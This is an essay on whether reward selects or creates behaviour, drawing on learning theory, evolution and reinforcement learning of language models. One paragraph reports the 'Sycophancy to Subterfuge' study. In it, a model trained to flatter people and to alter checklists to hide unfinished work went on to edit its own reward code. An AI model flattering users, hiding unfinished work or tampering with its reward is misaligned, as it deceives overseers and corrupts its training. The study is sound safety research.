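The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar claim in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960). He said that every real gain in knowledge requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to choose among them, and a way to keep the ones chosen. Variation can be "blind" in his sense without being random. A radar beam sweeps the sky in a regular pattern, but the sweep is blind because it isn't guided by advance knowledge of where the aeroplane is.

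Campbell knew that people and animals often do much better than blind search. He thought the shortcuts they use came from earlier blind search and still involve some blind search. For example, a person looking for the door can search the room by eye instead of walking into the walls, and natural selection produced the eye.

This view can explain almost anything, which is a weakness. Whenever someone has a good idea straight away, Campbell can say that selection took place earlier or where we couldn't observe it. Staddon and Simmelhag could credit every new behaviour to variation in much the same way. To test the claim, we need a kind of learning that we understand well enough to see whether it generates and rejects candidates.

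Godfrey-Smith thinks Pavlov's kind of learning is an example of learning without selection. Suppose one nerve cell responds to food and another responds to a bell, and both connect to a third cell that makes a dog salivate. At first only the food cell can set off the third cell. If the bell regularly comes with the food, the bell cell keeps firing at the same time as the third cell, and the connection between them gets stronger until the bell alone makes the dog salivate. The dog has learned something useful without trying out a series of responses and dropping the ones that failed. An animal that couldn't tell good results from bad could learn this way.

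Godfrey-Smith agrees that natural selection built this mechanism, but argues that the mechanism does not itself work by selection. It may have evolved before learning by reward, since biologists have found this sort of learning in many more kinds of animal, including a worm with only 302 nerve cells. He is careful about this evidence, because failing to find a kind of learning in spiders, for example, doesn't prove that spiders can't do it.

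Godfrey-Smith also thinks that Dennett sometimes makes testing in the head sound too easy. For Dennett, it can be enough that an animal uses information from its surroundings to filter what it does, but a dog responding to a bell also does this. Godfrey-Smith says that an inner version of trial and error must include something that assesses the likely consequences of an action before the animal performs it.

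He gives the example of an animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall to the ground. An animal that learns only by reward might shake the branch by accident one day and then keep doing it, whereas one that understood the cause could shake it deliberately the first time. When researchers set New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle of this kind, only the children solved it without first finding the answer by accident. The children may have imagined several actions and chosen the best, as Dennett would expect. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether understanding a cause always works this way.

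If he is right, useful new behaviour does not come only from generating and testing. This would be a problem for Dennett and Campbell, but hardly for Skinner's sculptor analogy, since repeated selection may create some behaviours even if others arise differently.

Godfrey-Smith uses "operant conditioning" only for learning that adds to an animal's repertoire, which fits this more modest claim. By that definition, a pigeon that learns to turn in circles has probably undergone operant conditioning. A pigeon that learns to peck a key for food may not have, because pigeons peck anyway, even though this is probably the most famous example of operant conditioning.

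### The same dispute about natural selection

Philosophers of biology have argued over whether natural selection explains why complex traits arise or only why they spread. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober illustrates the second view with a school that lets children into a certain room only if they can read at a certain level. The entrance rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, who is one of them, can. To explain that, we would have to talk about Sam's lessons and his parents. Sober thinks natural selection likewise explains the make-up of a population but not why any individual member has the traits it has.

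Karen Neander objected in *What Does Natural Selection Explain?* (1988) and *Pruning the Tree of Life* (1995) that Sober's argument leaves out the effects of repeated selection. The children in Sober's room do not have children of their own. In a real population, the survivors of one round are the parents of the next, so selection affects which new variants are likely to appear.

To illustrate her point with invented figures, suppose a complex trait needs two mutations, A and then B, and that A is useful even without B. Each generation has a million births, and B occurs in one birth in a million. If only ten newborns per generation carry A, the two mutations will occur together about once in 100,000 generations. If selection spreads A through the whole population, they will occur together about once per generation. B is no more common than before, but it now nearly always occurs in a newborn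 that carries A, where it can complete the trait.

Sober's reply, *Natural Selection and Distributive Explanation* (1995), still denied that selection explains the traits of individuals. The two positions are closer than they look. Selection can make it much more likely that some animal will be born with both mutations, even though what explains why this particular animal has them is still its parents and a copying error.

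Similarly, we can ask whether an earlier reward explains a particular later performance or only the mix of performances. The pigeon's first half turn has immediate causes, such as how its weight was shifting at the time. Sober's reasoning suggests that the reward for quarter turns explains why half turns became likely, while the bird's movements explain this particular half turn.

But natural selection removes some animals and leaves others to breed without altering the survivors, whereas a reward alters the pigeon itself. The bird that makes the half turn is the same bird that earned food for the quarter turns, and earning that food changed its nervous system. This difference supports Skinner, because even if Sober is right about evolution, an earlier reward can be among the causes of a particular later movement.

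### Programs that improve by selection

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system of the same name that uses language models to write computer programs. The models' weights, the numbers that determine how they respond, stay the same throughout, so we can study repeated selection separately from changes inside the learner.

To start AlphaEvolve, a person provides a program and an evaluator, which is code that runs programs and scores them. AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database and shows it to a language model, along with some other programs that have scored well. The model suggests changes, and the evaluator scores the new version. The system stores promising versions in the database, where they can become starting points for further changes.

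One of the tasks was to find a faster way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method needs 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen published a method for two-by-two matrices in 1969, and applying it twice reduces the number to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. According to its developers, this was the first improvement on Strassen's method for such matrices in 56 years.

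The language models started with a standard program for searching for such methods and kept improving it, rather than writing the new method directly. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, it took 15 successive changes to reach the successful version. The evaluator scored each program on the smallest number of multiplications it achieved and on how many of its runs achieved it. A program that reached 49 in half its runs would score better than one that reached it in a tenth of them, so a change could raise the score long before any program reached 48.

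This is a good answer to the objection about the path. The people who wrote the evaluator could check an answer, but they couldn't have put a 48-step method into it, because nobody knew one. They did choose the measure of success and provide a respectable starting program. The language models had also learned from a vast amount of human code, so the programs they suggested were far from random.

To find out what the repetition added, the researchers ran a version in which the model always received the original program instead of the best ones found so far. It could make as many suggestions as before, and the evaluator still scored them, but the model couldn't build on any improvement. With the same amount of computing, this version did worse than the full system on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Both versions used the same model, so the difference came from letting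 it build on earlier successes. The restricted version might still have reached the same results eventually, just as someone might guess 20 choices correctly at once.

The improvement was in the system as a whole, including its database. If someone deleted the stored programs, the language models would be no better at the problem than on the first day, because none of the scores had changed the models' weights.

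## The view that reward creates by changing what the learner computes

In most reinforcement learning, reward changes the learner itself, unlike the scores in AlphaEvolve. Many of a neural network's behaviours depend on the same parameters, so each change can affect answers the network has never given. On the third view, this is how reward creates new behaviour.

### How a reward changes a policy

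Suppose a learner chooses one action in one situation. It takes action a with probability π(a), which depends on its parameters, θ. Its average reward J is the sum, over all the actions, of each action's probability times its reward:

J = Σ π(a) R(a)

To increase J, the learner should change θ in the direction that makes J rise fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient and write as ∇J. The rewards themselves don't depend on θ, so only the probabilities matter:

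∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

The learner can't work out this sum, because it would have to know the reward for every action. But ∇π(a) is equal to π(a) ∇log π(a), by the usual rule for differentiating a logarithm, so the sum becomes

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

This is an average over the actions the learner actually takes, weighted by how often it takes them, so the learner can estimate it from experience. It takes an action, receives a reward, and changes θ by

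step size × R(a) × ∇log π(a)

The program calculates which change to its parameters would make the action it just took more likely, then makes that change in proportion to the reward.

Programmers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from the reward and call the result the advantage. This doesn't alter the gradient on average, because the actions' probabilities add up to 1, so their changes cancel out. It makes the estimates less noisy, and it gives actions that did worse than average a negative advantage, so the update makes them less likely.

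An action with zero probability contributes nothing to the weighted sum, and a rare one contributes very little. This is the mathematical form of the selectionist's point about timing. But the formula doesn't limit what else changes when θ changes.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced the best-known version for language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As in the earlier example of eight answers, GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, but it then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO also gives no further credit for raising a token's probability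 once it has risen by a set fraction, often a fifth, in one round. At that setting, a token can go from 50% to about 60% in a round, but a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%.

### Grading an answer and supplying one

Supervised learning can use almost the same update, but the program increases the probability of the label instead of its own answer. *Evaluative Feedback Week #2*, a set of university lecture slides, calls the feedback from a label instructive and the feedback from a reward evaluative.

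An example with three actions shows how much this matters. Language models and many other learners use a softmax policy, which gives each action a score and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the step size is 1. The learner tries the first action and gets an advantage of −1. The update lowers the first action's score by 0.5 and raises the other two scores by 0.4 and 0.1. The table compares the result with that of training on a label that marks the third action as correct.

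| Action | Before | After punishing the first action | After a label for the third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The learner hasn't tried the second or third action. Both become more likely after the punishment only because the first becomes less likely and the probabilities must sum to 1, as with Minsky's animal that turned right more often after penalties for turning left. Almost all of the gain goes to the second action, which was already common, whether or not it is any good. If the third action is the right one, the punishment hardly helps, whereas the label triples that action's probability in one step.

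Reinforcement learning involves more than the selection described so far. In the first edition of their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe trial-and-error learning as both selectional and associative, because the learner selects among alternatives and connects the ones it selects with particular situations. They say that natural selection lacks the associative part and supervised learning lacks the selectional part.

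The learner in the table faced only one situation, so it had nothing to associate. Most learners face many similar situations, and what they learn in one affects what they do in others.

### A reward for something the learner never did

Suppose a learner describes its situation with two features. The first is 1 if there is a lever in front of it, and the second is 1 if a light is on. A lever with the light off is (1, 0), and a lever with the light on is (1, 1). Each feature has a weight. The learner adds up the weights of the features that are present and presses the lever with probability 1/(1 + e^−total). Both weights start at zero, so the probability is 0.50 whether the light is on or off.

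With the light off, the learner happens to press the lever and gets an advantage of 1. The update raises the lever's weight to 0.5 but leaves the light's weight at zero, because the light was off. The total is now 0.5, and the probability of pressing with the light off rises to about 0.62.

With the light on, the total is also 0.5, so the probability of pressing the lever rises to about 0.62 there too. The learner has never pressed the lever with the light on, and may never have seen the light on. If it had stored a separate probability for each situation, the probability with the light on would still be 0.50.

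The effect can also make behaviour worse. Suppose the learner next presses the lever with the light on and gets an advantage of −1. Both weights fall by about 0.38, and the probability of pressing with the light on drops to 0.44. The probability of pressing with the light off also drops, from 0.62 to 0.53, even though the learner had only ever gained by pressing with the light off.

In any learner that uses the same parameters in different situations, a reward changes more than how often the learner repeats things it has already done. The argument that reward only selects relied on the assumption that a reward changes nothing else.

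This doesn't show that the reward created anything. The learner already pressed the lever half the time, so only the frequency of pressing changed in the new setting. The effect spread from one situation to the other because the designer had included the lever as a feature in both descriptions. If the descriptions had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), which share no feature, the effect would not have spread. A selectionist can argue that the behaviour generalised through existing features, and that the reward only changed how much one of them counted.

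Small changes in what a model computes can have a large effect when an answer has many steps. Suppose a correct answer has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will produce the whole answer about once in ten billion attempts, which in practice means never. If rewards on other problems raise each step to 50%, it will produce the answer about once in a thousand attempts, without ever having been rewarded for it. It is correct to call this generalisation from existing features, and also correct to say that the model can now do something that used to be out of reach.

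Some methods spread credit further because they also estimate how good each situation is. Suppose a robot once went from the hall to the kitchen and found nothing. Another day its owner started it in the kitchen, where it opened a cupboard and got a reward. A simple policy-gradient update would only make the robot more likely to open the cupboard. A method that estimates value would also rate the kitchen more highly, and so make the robot more likely to go there from the hall. The robot might then walk from the hall to the cupboard, a route it has never taken.

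### Reward as a chisel

In an influential post, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is better understood as a tool for shaping an agent, which chisels "cognitive grooves" into its network. This contrasts with the view, which people often assume, that a trained agent wants reward. In a standard policy-gradient method, a separate procedure uses the reward to change the network's parameters, and the network doesn't receive the reward as an input.

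Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update, and over time the updates build up tendencies such as grabbing nearby rubbish. The robot later learns what the button does. Turner questions the common expectation that it would then seize the button, because its training gave it tendencies to do with rubbish and did not encourage it to care about the button.

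The first version of the post said that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general, and now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The lever example shows why the correction was needed. Both weights were zero when the learner first pressed the lever, so nothing in its calculations favoured pressing, and it pressed by chance. There was no connection between the lever and pressing for the reward to strengthen, so the update created one.

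This is the best short case I know for the third view. Selection explains why the learner keeps pressing, but the learner now also has a rule that applies to every situation with a lever, and that rule was not among the alternatives it had tried. A selectionist could answer that this setting of the weights was available from the start, but it was available only in the sense that the untrained pigeon could already hold its head at 19 centimetres.

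Denison and colleagues later tested something close to Turner's button in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They rewarded a language model for flattering people and for altering checklists to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its own reward, which it had never been rewarded for doing. The model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials.

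The result shows that a trained model will sometimes interfere with its reward, though Turner's account allows for this when earlier rewards have encouraged cheating. It also looks like a real case of the lever example, since rewards for some kinds of cheating led to another kind. The model already knew how to edit code, and the rewards added a tendency to use that skill in a new way.

### Is reward enough?

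In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton had made the much broader proposal that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises its supply of food, for example, has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and perhaps mislead other squirrels about where they are. Nobody has to reward perception or memory separately, because the squirrel needs both to get the food. They didn't guarantee that a learner would acquire these abilities in a reasonable amount of time.

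Herbert Roitblat replied in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that rewards select among available alternatives but cannot create them. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat, however much it would benefit. He also thinks the paper's argument is circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at achieving them by reward, and then explains intelligence by the pursuit of reward.

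Roitblat's main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its developers described it as starting from a blank slate, with no human knowledge of the games beyond the rules, but Roitblat lists what they built into it. The network receives a board position and produces a probability for each move, so it doesn't have to learn that it is playing a game, that players take turns, or that it can't pile up the stones. The developers also supplied a method for searching through possible continuations.

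AlphaZero learned to judge which moves are good in Go positions that nobody had ever seen. Its judgements were close to random before training, and its developers could not have given it the ones it learned. It only selects among existing moves in the sense that the rules of Go allow every move it plays, and the same is true of every Go champion in history. The search deserves some of the credit, since the network learns partly by imitating the moves that the search favours, but the network still learns to tell good positions from bad ones from the results of games.

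In a comment beneath the TechTalks article, a reader objects that neither Skinner nor the DeepMind researchers thought brains start as blank slates. That seems fair, and it weakens both sides a little. Almost nobody believes that reward could create intelligence out of nothing, but it is less clear how much structure a learner needs before reward can produce intelligence.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) that when Silver and his co-authors claim reward is enough for intelligence, they don't clearly separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. If evolution counts as maximising reward, the claim is obviously true, because evolution produced us. If they mean an animal learning from rewards during its life, Byrnes thinks the claim is mostly false, because brains also learn in other ways.

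To show why, Byrnes imagines redesigning the brain of a man called Ned so that every bad experience adjusts all the connections that contributed to it. Ned goes camping in the outback, hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The adjustment makes him less keen on camping there, as intended. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. Byrnes thinks real brains avoid this by training much of perception to predict what comes next, without using reward.

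Byrnes's other example is a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the notes should get more reward when the song is better. But a bird that sings badly needs more practice, so the part that controls whether it practises should get more reward when the song is worse. A single reward signal can't do both, and he cites research suggesting that birds' brains use separate signals.

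Byrnes considers the reply that a system with all these parts would still be doing reinforcement learning, just a more sophisticated kind. He doesn't object to that, but says he didn't get that impression from the paper.

Byrnes's argument is about whether reward is sufficient, and it does not refute the third view. Ned's brain is an extreme case of what that view describes, because one bad experience changes how he perceives things, even in situations he has never been in. Byrnes objects that this power would do harm if nothing restrained it. But his argument does suggest that an animal's learned features come mainly from prediction, and that reward determines how the animal uses them. Language models learn in a similar order, since they are pretrained on text before they receive most of their rewards.

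### Answers with no probability

The third view still has to account for answers that a learner never gives. The first version of *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) cannot discover a correct answer if the base model gives it a probability of exactly zero. According to the proof, the model never produces the answer, so the answer contributes nothing to the gradient and its probability stays at zero after every update.

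The argument begins correctly, but its conclusion doesn't follow if answers share parameters, because rewarding other answers also changes those parameters. A counterexample is the pigeon that learned to hold its head higher. It had no chance of holding its head at 19 centimetres at first, but rewards for lower heights brought that height within its range. It does follow that reward cannot directly reinforce an answer that has no chance of occurring until something else has made it possible.

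For language models the question hardly arises. A softmax policy never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, because e raised to any score is positive. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this even in the first version, and a later version drops the theorem. It analyses an idealised form of training instead, in which the model maximises its reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. If q(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y, and R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy is

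π(y) = q(y) e^(βR(y)) / Z

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model is right 10% of the time and e^β is 9, the new policy is right 50% of the time. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so an answer that made up a third of the base model's correct answers also makes up a third of the new policy's.

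This is pure selection, because training changes only how often each answer occurs. But Wu and colleagues point out that it can still bring an answer within practical reach. If the base model solves a problem once in 20,000 attempts and e^β is 1,000, the new policy solves it about once in 21. Someone limited to 1,000 attempts would probably fail with the base model but easily succeed with the new policy. By Li and Liu's standard, which depends on what a model can produce with limited sampling, this would count as creation, even though the reward only reweighted existing answers.

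The idealised update also can't make a model worse at any question, since it never lowers the total probability of the correct answers. But real training does make models lose some answers they could previously find, as Wu and colleagues report, so it must do something besides reweighting each question's answers separately. Shared parameters and chance in which answers the model samples are probably both part of the explanation. A model can lose an answer without losing the skill needed to produce it, though. In the number puzzles that *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studies, RLVR mostly made certain ways of starting a solution rarer, and the model could still carry them out.

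If no behaviour has a probability of exactly zero, the practical limit is the number of samples. A model that fails a problem 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the model that never edited its reward code in 100,000 trials could have a true rate as high as 3 in 100,000, but the model trained on cheating edited its reward code at about 45 times that rate.

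### How rare can a good answer be?

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how much a learner depends on its base model. It measures this with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of the best policy's probability of giving a response to the base model's. If the best policy gives a certain proof half the time and the base model gives it once in 20,000 attempts, the ratio is 10,000, which is roughly how many samples we would need before a good response turned up by chance.

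They then distinguish the number of responses that someone has to grade from the number that the model has to generate. In their setting, the learner has a fixed set of features and only learns how much each one matters, as in the lever example. This is like training only the last layer of a language model and freezing everything before it.

In this setting, a learner can need few grades even without good coverage. The number of grades that one known method needs depends on the number of features, not on how rare good responses are, because a grade for a bad response also gives information about good ones. Suppose the reward depends on ten features of a proof. A learner could work out how much each feature matters from the grades of a modest number of failed proofs, and so know what a good proof should look like before producing one.

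The learner would still have to find such a proof. Foster and colleagues show that any method in their framework has to draw at least roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient, unless the penalty for leaving the base model is so strong that the best policy stays close to it anyway. So a learner can learn a lot about responses it has never given, but it can't avoid the search. This limit applies to learners that get their responses by sampling from a model, so it doesn't apply if a person writes the proof and shows it to the learner.

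Foster and colleagues also describe a method, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It uses extra samples from the base model to narrow the search when choosing which responses to try. They prove that changing only the training objective and exploring with the resulting policies cannot do as well in a reasonable amount of time.

With some further assumptions, a learner can explore one token at a time, and the number of tries it needs then depends on how well the base model covers each token instead of the whole response. This helps with long responses such as proofs, because a model may give every token of a proof a reasonable probability and still almost never produce the whole proof. The reduction is similar to that in the example with 20 left-or-right choices, where rewarding each choice separately reduced a million tries to about 40.

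All of these results take the base model's coverage as given. Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that learning to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage without anyone aiming for it. They find that coverage predicts how well later training will work better than the prediction error that developers usually track does. If they are right, two base models that predict text equally well could respond very differently to the same rewards, because one occasionally produces good answers and the other almost never does.

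## Were the successful answers already in the language model?

Researchers can estimate a base model's coverage by giving it the same problem hundreds of times. If the model solves it at least once, the model could already produce a correct answer for reward to select.

### Hundreds of attempts at one problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

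pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail on its first attempt, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A model's pass@k on a benchmark is its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, averaged over the problems.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

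pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If 2 out of 10 attempts are correct, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is about 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give 49%, and on average that shortcut gives figures that are too low.

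Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems on any attempt and never solves the other 20. After training, it has a 50% chance on each of 60 problems and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30% of the benchmark on average and the base model solves 4%. With 27 attempts, both solve about 60%. With 256, the base model solves about 80%, while the trained model still solves 60%.

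If reward only makes existing answers more frequent, a base model with enough attempts should solve every problem that the trained model solves. If the trained model still solves problems that the base model doesn't, training may have added new behaviour. If the base model succeeds, even on its 200th attempt, it could already produce the answer. Failure is less conclusive, because a model that fails 256 times might have succeeded on the 300th attempt.

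### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They compared each model with a version trained with RLVR. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from primary-school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students. They also tested models that write code and a model that answers mathematical questions about images.

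The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. The pattern was much the same for code and images. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Even trained models that started nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind.

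A crossover could still hide some gains, because a trained model might learn to solve ten new problems while losing the ability to solve twenty others. Yue and colleagues therefore compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

They also checked whether the base model had reached its correct answers by luck, since a model can reason badly and still get the right number. They read every correct answer to the school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. The same was true for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. Luck is much less of a concern for code, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

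Yue and colleagues' last check used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over the text's tokens. They generated 16 answers to each of two AIME problems with both the base model and the trained one. The base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers. They concluded that all of the trained model's lines of reasoning were already present in the base model.

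This evidence seems weaker to me than the rest. It comes from only two problems, and an average over a long answer can hide a few very unlikely tokens. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives ten of them a probability of 10% each, where a typical answer would have tokens with a probability of 90%. Those ten tokens raise the answer's perplexity by only about 2%, but they make the whole answer about 3.5 billion times less likely.

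Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by distillation, that is, on worked solutions from a stronger model. It scored well above its base model however many attempts they allowed. So the test can detect when training extends what a model can do, and it found such an extension after distillation but not after training with reward.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods. They suggest that these methods may explore badly, or may need to let a model act over many steps and see the results. They also leave open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

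### Rewards that carry no information

If the answers are already in the model, even poor rewards might bring them out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen that specialises in mathematics, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. An earlier version of the paper reports a rise of 24.1 points from rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label.

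Random rewards should raise each token's probability as often as they lower it, so any consistent effect is surprising. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round, often a fifth of its current value in either direction. A token at 1% can reach this limit by rising or falling. A token at 90% can reach it only by falling, because rising by a fifth would take it past 100%. The limit therefore cuts short some decreases in a common token's probability but no increases, which makes common tokens more common.

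Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, although it cannot run it. It did this in 65% of its answers before training, and random or otherwise uninformative rewards raised the share to over 90%. Writing code apparently helps with these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a compatible account, in which clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely the model's choices are spread.

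A random reward contains no information about mathematics. If training on one makes a model better at mathematics, the ability must have come from somewhere else, presumably pretraining. This is a very clear example of reward selecting existing behaviour without creating new behaviour, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

Uninformative rewards often produced no gain in other families of models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The starting score may also have been too low. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short commentary on the paper, notes that critics put the untrained model at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If they are right, random rewards added about 6.5 points and true rewards about 14, so more than half of the gain from true rewards depended on the rewards being informative. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several papers of this kind. They argue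 that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding those examples requires no further training.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the rise in the score to data contamination, meaning that the test problems may have been in Qwen's pretraining text. If so, the answers would literally have been in the model already, and we could learn very little about reasoning from the higher score.

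The experiment shows that a higher score after RLVR doesn't establish that the rewards taught the model anything. Informative rewards may still work differently from random ones.

### Evidence that training extends the base model's reach

Some researchers think Yue and colleagues stopped training too soon. Mingjie Liu and colleagues claim in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), by Cai, Fang and colleagues, cites *ProRL* as showing that longer, carefully controlled training can do this. If so, the crossover is specific to fairly short training and is not a general effect of reward.

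Cai and colleagues worked on the problems that ordinary RLVR learns nothing from because every attempt fails. Their method repeats three steps for three rounds. First, they let the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times to find the ones it can barely solve or just fails to solve. Next, a teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model trains on the solutions. Finally, the model trains with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

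They tested five models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and on MATH-500. With 256 attempts per problem, the models solved on average 9.8 percentage points more of the problems than before training, whereas after ordinary RLVR they solved 0.5 points fewer. Counting each model separately, there were 538 cases in which a model failed all 256 attempts at a problem before training. After the three rounds, the models could solve 226 of these, but they could no longer solve 38 problems that they had solved before.

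The teacher makes this difficult to interpret. Over the three rounds, each model saw between 60 and 103 of the teacher's solutions. The teacher was told to stop halfway to check its work and to try a second approach. That number of solutions seems too few to teach much mathematics, but it might well be enough to pass on those habits. Cai and colleagues report no version that was given the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the rewards added.

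*Beyond Compression* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 and 40 easier problems. Each model had 224 attempts at each problem, spread over the original wording, paraphrases, versions with different numbers and translations into five languages. A model that had only memorised the original would do badly on many of these. Almost every model solved close to 100% of the easier problems, which left no room for training to extend what the models could solve. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems that each model solved at least once.

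| Model | Base | After distillation by Li and colleagues | Developer's released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47 | 77 | 90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55 | 83 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 15 | 45 | 37 |

These large increases count against the idea that all training after pretraining just makes old answers more frequent. But most of them did not come from reward, because both released Qwen models in the table learned by distillation from larger models. Only the released DeepSeek-Math learned from rewards. It scored lower than the distilled version, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Its rise from 15 to 37 can't be attributed to reward alone, because DeepSeek had trained it on worked solutions first.

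The results of Li and colleagues also cast some doubt on the curriculum study by Cai and colleagues, who report that Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the 2025 AIME in 256 attempts before their training. Li and colleagues tested on the 2025 and 2026 exams together. The base version of Qwen3-8B solved 27% of those problems in 48 attempts at the original wording, and the released version solved 57% in a single attempt. An unsuitable prompt or a tight length limit could explain why the score in the curriculum study was so much lower. If so, training might have raised that score by getting the model to finish its answers properly, without teaching it any new mathematics.

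### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the particular choices that account for the gain from RL, rather than only counting solved problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without first training it on worked demonstrations, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then changed how the base model generated its answers to see how much of the gain they could recover without training.

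They first tried sharpening the base model's own distribution, which means raising the probability of each complete answer to a power, here the fourth, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Three answers that start at 50%, 30% and 20% end up at about 87%, 11% and 2%. If RLVR only made a model's most likely answers even more likely, sharpening should have much the same effect.

Sharpening the distribution helped a little on MATH-500, where it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain for three models. On the AIME problems, it did not consistently improve on taking the most likely token at every step. Zhang and colleagues could only sharpen the distribution approximately, by repeatedly regenerating parts of each answer, and this procedure raised the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion from about 12% to 22%.

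This failure is compatible with the view that reward only selects among existing behaviour. Sharpening favours the answers to which the base model already gives the highest probability, while reward favours correct answers. These are often different when a model is wrong nine times out of ten. The result does count against the simpler idea that training only makes the model's most probable answers more probable.

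In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran both models on the same unfinished answer. The base model chose the next token as usual when both models had the same most likely token, and the researchers used the trained model's token when they differed. The models differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times in an answer. Using the trained model's tokens there raised the success rate to 18.44%, which recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

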